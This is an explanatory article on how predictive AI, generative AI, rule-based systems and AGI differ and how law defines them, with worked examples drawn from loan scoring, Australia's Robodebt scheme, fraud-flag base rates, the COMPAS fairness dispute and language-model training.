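# Predictive AI, generative AI and artificial general intelligence: how they differ and whether each needs its own rules

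## What the three labels name

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people associate with thinking, such as judging a loan application, translating a letter or planning a route. In public debate, people usually divide these systems into three kinds. *Predictive AI* estimates something unknown about a case, such as whether a borrower will default. *Generative AI* produces new text, images, sound or code. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks count and how to test for them. People also use AI to mean software that only follows rules an official wrote, such as the eligibility rules for a welfare benefit.

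Each of the three labels names a different property of a system, although they sound like stages of one progression from modest to powerful.

### The basic vocabulary

A *program* is a set of instructions that a computer carries out, such as the program in a microwave oven that counts down the seconds and cuts the power. A *rule* is an instruction with a condition, such as "if the applicant's savings exceed the limit, refuse the benefit". A *rule-based system* is software that applies rules written by people and learns nothing from data.

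A *model* is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output, like a formula that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area. The simplest such formula is price = *a* + *b* × area, where *a* and *b* are adjustable numbers. In *training*, a computer sets these numbers from examples, in this case by looking for the *a* and *b* that bring the formula's answers closest to the prices of flats already sold. Running a trained model, which engineers call *inference*, means giving it a new input and getting an output, as when a seller enters the size of a flat and gets an estimate. This does not change *a* or *b*. The large language models behind chatbots are trained and run in the same basic way, but they have billions of adjustable numbers instead of two.

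Training takes several forms. In *supervised learning*, each example comes with the right answer. A spam filter can learn this way from messages that users have marked as junk. In *self-supervised learning*, the answers come from the data itself. To train a phone keyboard that suggests words, a computer can hide the next word of a sentence somebody has written and adjust the model until its guesses improve. *Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error with a score, as when a program plays a video game thousands of times and the training makes the moves that raised the score more likely.

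An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools so that it can plan and act over many steps. A travel assistant, for example, searches the timetable, compares fares, fills in the booking form and tries a later train if the early one is full. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines the term somewhat more broadly in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Its definition covers any system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

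### Four separate properties

The most common way to divide AI systems is by what they produce. *Demystifying AI* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank New America, distinguishes predictive systems, which find patterns in existing data and use them to make forecasts or inferences, from generative systems, which use such patterns to create new content in response to a person's prompt. The primer gives an example of both from American health insurance. Journalists at STAT and ProPublica reported that large insurers used predictive tools to deny coverage, in Cigna's case in bulk and without proper medical review. Some doctors now use generative AI to write letters appealing denials.

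People sort AI systems by their output, by how engineers build them (rules or learning), by how broad their abilities are, and by whether they pursue goals. Here, a *goal-directed system* is one whose behaviour is best explained by an outcome it works towards, changing its actions when something blocks it. A satellite navigation unit that finds another way round a closed road is a simple example. In the table, bold type marks the property that defines each label.

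| Label | How people build it | What it puts out | How broad its abilities are | Whether it pursues goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | **Rules written by people** | Whatever the rules specify | Usually one task | Left open |
| Predictive AI | Usually learning from past cases | **An estimate of a defined outcome** | Usually one task | Left open |
| Generative AI | Learning | **New text, images, sound or code** | From one task to very many | Left open |
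| AGI | Left open | Left open | **The full range of human cognitive tasks** | Left open |
| Goal-directed system | Left open | Often actions | Left open | **Yes** |

Arguments about AI tend to go wrong when people fill in the "left open" cells from the nearest familiar example. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, shows that a machine can pursue a goal without having broad abilities or learning from data. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that human engineers gave it the rules of chess, which allow a machine to play legal moves but not good ones, and that the good moves came largely from its capacity to calculate how a game might continue. Its abilities were about as narrow as a machine's can be, but the best short explanation of its moves is that they served to win.

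An AI system's breadth is also separate from its ability to act in the physical world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that only writes text can therefore count as general-purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts much the same definition and excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems, even though they can kill pedestrians. A general-purpose model is not necessarily AGI, because it can handle a great many tasks and still fall short of people on some of them.

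Even the distinction between rules and learning is blurred, because some learning methods produce rules. Decision-tree learning, one of the examples in the OECD's discussion, turns past cases into a branching series of conditions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain figure and, if so, how long they have been employed. A loan officer could have written similar conditions, and reading them doesn't reveal whether a person wrote them or a system learned them from past cases.

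### One official heading for all of it

Governments have mostly preferred a single definition that covers every kind of AI. The most influential one comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD's member countries revised its definition of an "AI system" on 8 November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act closely follows the revised wording. But Congress had already put the 2019 wording into American law, where it remains in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

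| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | US law, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "human-defined" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | predictions, **content**, recommendations, decisions | predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| How outputs arise | No wording on this | The system "infers" from its input how to generate them | The system perceives environments, turns the perceptions into models and uses those models to form options |
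| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "real or virtual environments" |
| Variation between systems | Autonomy | Autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment | No wording on this |

The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI. In a note explaining the update, it described content as technically a subset of "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". On that view, the 2019 text already covered chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the new word only removed a doubt. It also means that the OECD does not treat generated text as a separate family of output, even if the division seems natural to users.

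The change to objectives went deeper. The explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) sets out several ways in which a system can have an objective:

- A developer can encode it directly, as in a game-playing program.
- It can be implicit in rules. A driving system may contain the instruction to stop at a red light, while the purpose of avoiding accidents appears nowhere in the code.
- It can be implicit in training data, as in a language model that learns to imitate human writing. The engineers may then not know which objectives the data contain.
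- It can be partly unknown at the start, as in a recommender system that gradually narrows down what a user likes.

According to the OECD, ChatGPT's objectives come partly from imitating text that people wrote and partly from reinforcement learning on people's feedback, so "human-defined" describes them poorly. But the OECD also maintains in its memorandum that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who began its development. It therefore did not endorse the idea that machines originate their own purposes when it dropped the old phrase. The new phrase also can't be used to identify goal-directed systems, since a red-light rule and a chatbot both satisfy it.

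The reference to adaptiveness matters in practice because some systems keep learning after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its owner's voice. The OECD points out that later adaptation may invalidate the result of a regulator's check at release. Giving assurances about every future version of a system is much harder than testing a fixed one.

The OECD says its definition of AI covers systems from simple to complex, including knowledge-based systems, in which people supply the rules. *What is AI?* describes a continuum with "no clear red line" and mentions optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text. Most people no longer think of this technology as AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods. It is therefore debatable whether a simple eligibility checker for a welfare benefit counts as AI. The OECD warns that even a simple system can carry risk.

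The American statutory definition doesn't use the word "content", but it still covers chatbots if content is a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It is less clear how "human-defined objectives" applies to them, because the phrase could refer to the objective people set when they chose to train a model to predict the next word, or to the aims the model then picked up from its data, which arguably nobody defined. The same section of the U.S. Code treats machine learning as one application of AI, in which systems improve from data "without being explicitly programmed", so Congress evidently took AI to be the wider category. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, kept the statutory definition and added a separate one for generative AI. Most recently, an order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI. *Trump's superintelligence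 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the term ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves the legal definitions unchanged for now.

### Two questions

Using the single term "AI" for every kind of system raises two questions that people often confuse. One is whether blurring the kinds harms policy, and the other is whether the law should sort AI by kind at all. Someone could believe that loose talk has done real damage and still want every legal duty to depend on what a system is for. It is also possible to want separate rules for each kind without believing that loose talk has done much harm.

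*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, observes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. It also cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function and policymakers by likeness to human performance, which may incline policymakers towards future threats. Showing that this loose usage causes harm would require cases in which lawmakers passed the wrong rule, or none, because one word covered different kinds of system. New America holds that generative AI has drawn attention away from predictive AI, especially where predictions inform consequential decisions about people. That may well be right, but neglecting predictive AI is not quite the same mistake as confusing it with generative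 AI.

The legal question is how to draft definitions. A statutory definition determines who has duties and what an agency may enforce, and in many jurisdictions courts give terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. The OECD leaves this open. It accepts that some techniques, such as machine learning, can raise particular concerns about bias and explainability, that some uses, such as decisions about public benefits, can matter more than others whatever the technique, and that a law may need criteria beyond the general definition.

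*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns of "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers base a rule on a proxy for what they care about and the proxy becomes less accurate over time. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still grew less and less effective. A legal category called "generative AI" could become outdated in the same way, and so could a list of regulated uses.

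## Fixed rules and statistical predictions

The phrase "deterministic predictive AI", which people sometimes use for everything that came before chatbots, combines two separate ideas. A system is *deterministic* if it always gives the same output for the same input, whether or not it predicts anything. A pocket calculator is deterministic, and so is a broken one that always shows 5 for 2 + 2. A deterministic system can be wrong or very complicated, and even its makers may be unable to explain it.

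Rule-based systems and predictive models differ in where their standards come from. Officials or legislators write the rules, and a rule-based system works out what they imply for the facts of a case, usually without predicting anything. For a predictive model, a computer derives the *weights*, the numbers that set how much each fact counts, from records of what happened to other people. A rule-based system is deterministic, and a predictive model normally is too once training has fixed its weights. An applicant who scores 29 on Monday will score 29 again on Friday if the facts are the same.

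*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a college that automates its admissions. If the college admits everyone with a test score above a threshold and at least one extracurricular activity, the software applies a policy that people chose. The college could instead train a model on past students' applications and first-year grades, and admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. In that case, the computer works out the policy. In a middle case, a model learns to imitate the past decisions of admissions officers. This model does not forecast anything, and it picks up whatever biases the officers had.

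### One applicant, two calculations

Suppose, with invented figures, that a public lender offers small hardship loans under a rule with three conditions:

> Approve the loan if income is at least 800 a fortnight **and** existing debts are at most 5,000 **and** the applicant has held the current job for at least 6 months.

An applicant named Dana earns 1,000 a fortnight, owes 4,000 and has held the same job for 12 months. Dana meets all three conditions, so the software approves the loan.

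The lender could instead use *logistic regression*, a statistical method so old and simple that lawyers can argue over whether EU law treats it as AI. It adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability of default:

> z = 0.4 − 0.15 × (income in hundreds) + 0.2 × (debts in thousands) − 0.05 × (months in job)
>
> probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In training, a computer looks for the four numbers in the first line that make the defaults and repayments in the lender's records most probable. The second line converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. For Dana, z = 0.4 − 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.9, so her probability of default is about 0.29.

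To turn the score into a decision, someone at the lender has to choose a cut-off, which is itself a written rule. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 25%, Dana gets no loan, even though the same facts satisfy the eligibility rule.

Running the model again gives 29% again because the calculation involves no randomness. The percentage describes the lender's uncertainty about whether Dana will default. If the model fits well, about 29 of every 100 people with scores like Dana's will default, but the model can't determine whether Dana will be one of them.

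The two procedures also respond differently to small changes. Under the rule, one dollar of debt above $5,000 turns approval into refusal, while a second year in the job makes no difference. In the score, every fact can offset the others, so four more months in the job would lower z to −1.1 and the estimate to just below 25%, and Dana would get the loan.

Fixed rules and statistical predictions also fail differently. A rule gives wrong results when its conditions don't match the law or purpose behind them, or when someone enters false facts. A bad condition causes the same error for everyone in the same position. A statistical score is wrong about some people even when the whole system works as designed.

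### A wrong rule at scale: Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Entitlement to these payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole financial year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the person could not explain the difference, the government treated it as undeclared income.

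In an invented example, a person earns 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then claims benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The year's income is 26,000, so averaging puts 1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The full benefit is 550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150. The person was entitled to the full 550 while out of work, but an income of 1,000 would have reduced it to 125. The software calculates an overpayment of 425 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total debt of 5,525, although the person reported everything truthfully and owes nothing. Averaging also understates the person's income in the months of work, but they claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

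Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly changes. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the official inquiry, reported on the Australian tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that few recipients fitted that description. Among those with any earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of people on youth payments, around 5% on the main unemployment payment and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. She claimed a student payment only for the second six months, but the system averaged her wages over the whole year.

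According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement of the victims' class action, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The court declared these debts invalid where officials had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate.

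Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt, but the scheme changed what they did when the records didn't match. According to the overview of the inquiry's final report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt the government sent out 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to disprove the figure themselves. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The letters gave no telephone number for the compliance team, because the department wanted people to respond online. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

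Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected averaging to become the normal method rather than a last resort. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 recipients, had debts based on it. Ordinary software bugs also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and counted some earnings twice when an employer's name did not match across records. But fixing these bugs would not have removed the central error, because the averaging worked as its designers intended.

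Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and said that the law did not need to change. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2021 the judge in the class action had seen little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. But in March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department while officials were drafting the cabinet proposal. It found too little admissible evidence to refer either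 for prosecution and cleared the other four. About 125,000 victims are due to share A$475 million in compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

The central calculation was division. It involved no training or forecasting, and it gave the same wrong answer every time.

### How a good model flags mostly honest people

A fraud-detection model can perform well and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. If 2% of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones will flag 180 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones.

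| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged claims, or 27%, are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than catching most of the fraud. To make half of the flags correct without missing more fraud, the designers would have to cut that 5% error rate to about 1.8%.

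A company selling this model could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, since it sorts 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

The *base rate* is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, here 2%. If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 2,200 and be right about 1,800, or 82%. Its results in one place may therefore be a poor guide to its results in another. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for decisions about releasing defendants before trial, which is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. The tool's thresholds are badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people.

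The harm done by the 490 wrong flags depends on what officials do next. An honest claimant may lose an afternoon if a caseworker looks at the file, but may be unable to pay the rent if the flag stops the payment. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the efficiency gained from a fraud detection system is in no way comparable to the harm of a wrongful accusation. That goes too far as a general statement, because undetected fraud also takes money from people who depend on the same budget. But it is a good reason to treat a flag as grounds for asking questions, as Australian officials did with mismatched records before Robodebt.

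### COMPAS and the dispute over fair errors

The most closely studied scoring system of this kind is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made COMPAS famous, reports that its scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not an input. The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), told the reporters that the factors included education and employment but kept the exact calculation secret. Defendants therefore could not check their scores, even though the same answers would always produce the same score.

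A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 and above as higher risk. Overall, the scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, with similar rates for Black and white defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend were more often rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more often rated low risk.

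| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of reoffending | 59% | 63% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (*false positive rate*) | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Rated lower risk, among those who did reoffend (*false negative rate*) | 47.7% | 28.0% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe answered that the tool was fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race, a property statisticians call *calibration*. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) points out that the two sides agreed on how the tool performed but had different views of what fairness requires.

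They could both be right about the numbers because of a mathematical constraint. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 60% of people labeled high-risk reoffend and 20% of people labeled low-risk do, so each label means the same thing in both groups. The groups differ only in how many people get each label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 300, of whom 180 reoffend | 600, of whom 360 reoffend |
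| Low-risk label | 700, of whom 140 reoffend | 400, of whom 80 reoffend |
| Base rate of reoffending | 32% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 680, or 18% | 240 of 560, or 43% |
| False negative rate | 140 of 320, or 44% | 80 of 440, or 18% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that this is unavoidable. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the share of high-risk labels that turn out correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then, for any group:

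> FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

When two groups have different base rates, no imperfect predictor can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both. On the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately well calibrated, but its false positive and false negative rates differed between groups.

A defendant who would not have reoffended has a strong interest in avoiding a high-risk label, and is more than twice as likely to get one in Group B as in the other group. This matters when a court decides which measure to care about. But *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a test of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends partly on whom the police arrest. Suppose they arrest another 500 people from Group B, all of whom get low-risk labels, and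 400 of them do not reoffend. The group's false positive rate falls from 43% to 25%, although nobody's score has changed and the tool treats no one better than before.

Engineers can still change which measure is unequal. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a procedure that adjusted the COMPAS scores so that they stayed calibrated while the high-risk and low-risk labels had equal error rates for both races. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova's proof. When error rates are equal but base rates are not, the formula implies that the high-risk label must be correct more often in one group than in the other. A court may or may not find this more acceptable than unequal error rates.

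*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had assembled their records incorrectly, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's main finding. A more serious problem is that the records show arrests, not offences. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and even a model that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce that pattern. A calibrated model can still have this problem, because the vendor measures calibration against the same arrests. The argument continues in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), which cites work by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who says that most researchers do not measure racial bias by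 false positive rates.

### Whether predictions should drive decisions about people

*Against Predictive Optimization* extends the argument beyond the choice of a fairness measure. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues coined the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS meets all three conditions. Navigation software that forecasts traffic doesn't qualify because it makes no decision about an individual, nor does Indiana's automated welfare eligibility system, because it applied hand-written rules. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, chose eight with serious consequences, and checked each of the eight against seven objections.

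| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A court sets higher bail because of a predicted risk, and the higher bail itself makes reoffending more likely |
| The measurable outcome differs from the one that matters | ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for extra care, predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs |
| The training data differ from the people the system will judge | The lender Upstart has repayment records only for people who got a loan |
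| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two facts about a defendant predicts about as well as COMPAS |
| Error rates differ between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare screening tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one elsewhere |
| A real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings | Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of benefit fraud, on the strength of a predictive system, often had no way to correct false data |
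| People adapt to the score | A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

The researchers found at least partial evidence for each objection in each of the eight systems. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a particular system before anyone uses it. They argue that civil society currently has to prove harm again and again. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues do not call for a complete ban. They accept that a travel agency may predict who is likely to book a holiday, but they would demand more justification when the stakes are high, people cannot go elsewhere, or the system imposes burdens such as detention.

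The objection about decisions is the most serious, because better data and bigger models do not resolve it. A university might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because the course is too hard and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring would help only the first, and the prediction does not show which student that is. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues discuss other researchers' defence of prediction, which uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all a person needs. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues looked for consequential decisions about people with this structure and found none. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) address the gap between the prediction problems that designers set themselves and the interventions that follow. The paper's 35 authors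 include all four who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*.

Defenders of scoring ask what would replace it. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant is also making a prediction, based on experience and intuition. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, and a judge's hunch leaves no record that anyone can test. Most of the seven objections also apply to judges, who never learn what the people they detained would have done if released, work from the same arrest records, and see defendants who are trying to make a good impression. Written rules have weaknesses too, because legislators rarely test whether a rule achieves its aim and organised groups lobby for conditions that favour them.

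*Against Predictive Optimization* sets out this case and concedes part of it. A formal system makes discrimination easier to see, and ProPublica could measure the error rates of COMPAS only because courts had recorded its scores. But such systems may be only slightly more accurate than people. The researchers Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS did. That finding weakens both the claim that the tool improves on human judgment and the claim that it is worse, though results from an experiment may not apply to judges with a full docket.

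The reply therefore works against a blanket rejection of scoring, which the paper does not propose, but is much weaker against its proposal about the burden of proof. A developer can measure whether judges do worse than a model for a particular court and decision. The paper's evidence is also uneven. Many of its entries rest on studies of similar systems or on the researchers' own analysis, partly because companies disclose so little. The eight systems were also chosen for their serious consequences, so they do not represent every use of prediction.

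Institutions have alternatives to relying on either a predictive score or a hunch. They can train a simple formula that staff can work out by hand, and across a range of tasks such formulas have been nearly as accurate as more complex models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, kept using simpler regression models after finding that complex ones did only slightly better. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues suggest allocating scarce college places by a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Unlike the other procedures described here, a lottery is deliberately random, and they consider it unsuitable for setting bail, where people in the same position should get the same treatment.

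### Which controls fit

The usual legal protections against bad automated decisions are notice, reasons, appeal, testing against known outcomes and comparing error rates across groups. They accomplish different things for written rules than for learned scores.

| Control | Rule-based system | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is involved | Works | Works |
| Reasons | Can be complete: the condition and the fact that failed it | Partial: which facts raised the score, but not why they should count |
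| Appeal | Can correct the facts or overturn the rule | Can correct the facts, but can hardly disprove a forecast |
| Testing against known outcomes | Compare with cases that experts have worked out under the law | Compare with past cases kept out of training |
| Comparing error rates across groups | Useful, once somebody has established the correct answers | Essential, but somebody must first choose the measure |

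Telling people that a decision is automated takes little effort, and the other safeguards depend on it, since nobody can challenge a calculation they don't know about. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments tell the public when they automate decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. It also recommended a clear path to review, and publication of the underlying rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publication might well have been enough to expose Robodebt's error, because anyone who knew that benefits depended on fortnightly income could have seen the mistake in a one-line description of the averaging.

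Giving reasons and allowing appeals suits rules because both sides can argue about the same text. If the hardship lender refuses someone for having debts of 5,200, the applicant can show that the true figure is 4,800, or argue that the limit breaks the law. With the score, the lender can tell Dana that her debts added 0.8 to the total and her income subtracted 1.5. Dana can correct a wrong entry, but no document can prove that she will repay a loan she has not yet received. A defendant in custody is in a worse position, because detention removes the chance to prove the forecast wrong. Beyond correcting errors, a person can usefully contest only whether the institution should rely on this kind of prediction at all, and that requires evidence about thousands of other cases, which an individual rarely has.

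Meaningful appeals also need staff. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues treat this cost as a particular problem for machine learning, because its models are harder to explain. Robodebt suggests that agencies have an incentive to avoid the cost even when the system is simple. Its calculation could be done on paper, but the predicted savings still depended on keeping officials out of the process.

Learned scores have an advantage in testing. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why systems built for one task are well suited to it. The designers have defined the outcome, so an evaluator knows what to measure. The system accepts a limited range of inputs, so the tests can cover its intended uses. Different evaluators with the same data and measures can reproduce each other's results. Such tests have exposed failures.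 The healthcare technology company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An independent study in 2021 measured 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version of the tool.

Past outcomes can mislead the tester too. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A test on past patients would have confirmed the pattern, and a hospital that relied on it might have stopped giving these patients the intensive care that lowered their risk. Lenders have a related problem, since they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. The usual remedy is to approve some applicants at random from below the cut-off and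 see whether they repay, but this costs money and can't be done for some decisions.

For a rule, the known outcome is the answer the law requires. An expert can work through a few dozen varied cases by hand and compare the results with the software's. Testing one invented claimant with 13 fortnights of work and 13 without would have exposed the fault in Robodebt before the first letter went out. Comparing groups also helps. An auditor who sorted the errors by type of employment would have found that averaging was accurate for people with steady pay but went wrong for those with irregular work.

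Lawmakers now rely heavily on audits. Wang, Selbst and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and New York City's local laws both provide for some form of outside or structured assessment of how well a system performs and whom it harms. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the welfare agency's staff, records that the government accepted 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle.

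Recent findings from Australia show that an audit can fail because officials mislead the auditor, rather than because of the technology. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in early 2017, a few months after the scheme began operating in full. According to *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, a senior official intentionally misled that investigation. The social services department first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging and withheld the 2014 advice that cast doubt on it. When the Ombudsman pressed for the older advice, the department provided it but gave a false reason why it no longer applied. The scheme ran for more than two more years. An auditor who depends on the agency for documents needs the power to demand them, and ideally enough access to run test cases through the software.

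Even after faults are found in an automated system, people can disagree about when it is safe to switch it back on. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Australia was about to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because the software was full of errors and the system did not properly carry out government welfare policy. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

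## Generative models

Generative models produce new material by sampling from patterns learned in training. The best-known kind is the large language model. As with the hardship lender's score, training is a search for the numbers that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For a language model, each outcome is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text someone has written.

### Learning to predict the next token

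Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The patient took the tablets with water". The computer feeds the model everything up to "with", and the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The computer then calculates an error score, which engineers call the *loss*:

> loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the model gave "water" a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. At 25% it would be 1.39, and at 100%, zero. The computer works out how a tiny change in each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers would affect the loss, then moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with other passages, over trillions of tokens. This is self-supervised learning, the same method used to train the phone keyboard that suggests words.

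This stage, *pre-training*, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a *base model*. To predict the next token well in text from much of the internet, the model has to learn grammar, facts, a sense of style and some arithmetic, although no engineer set these as tasks. However, a base model is an awkward assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists.

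The loss also measures how likely a text is, not whether it is true. If the training data contain little about a minor scholar, the model may assign a higher probability to an invented book title than to an admission of ignorance. Developers have reduced such fabrications, or *hallucinations*, through later training but have not eliminated them.

### Sampling an answer

To write an answer, the software runs the model on the user's question, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

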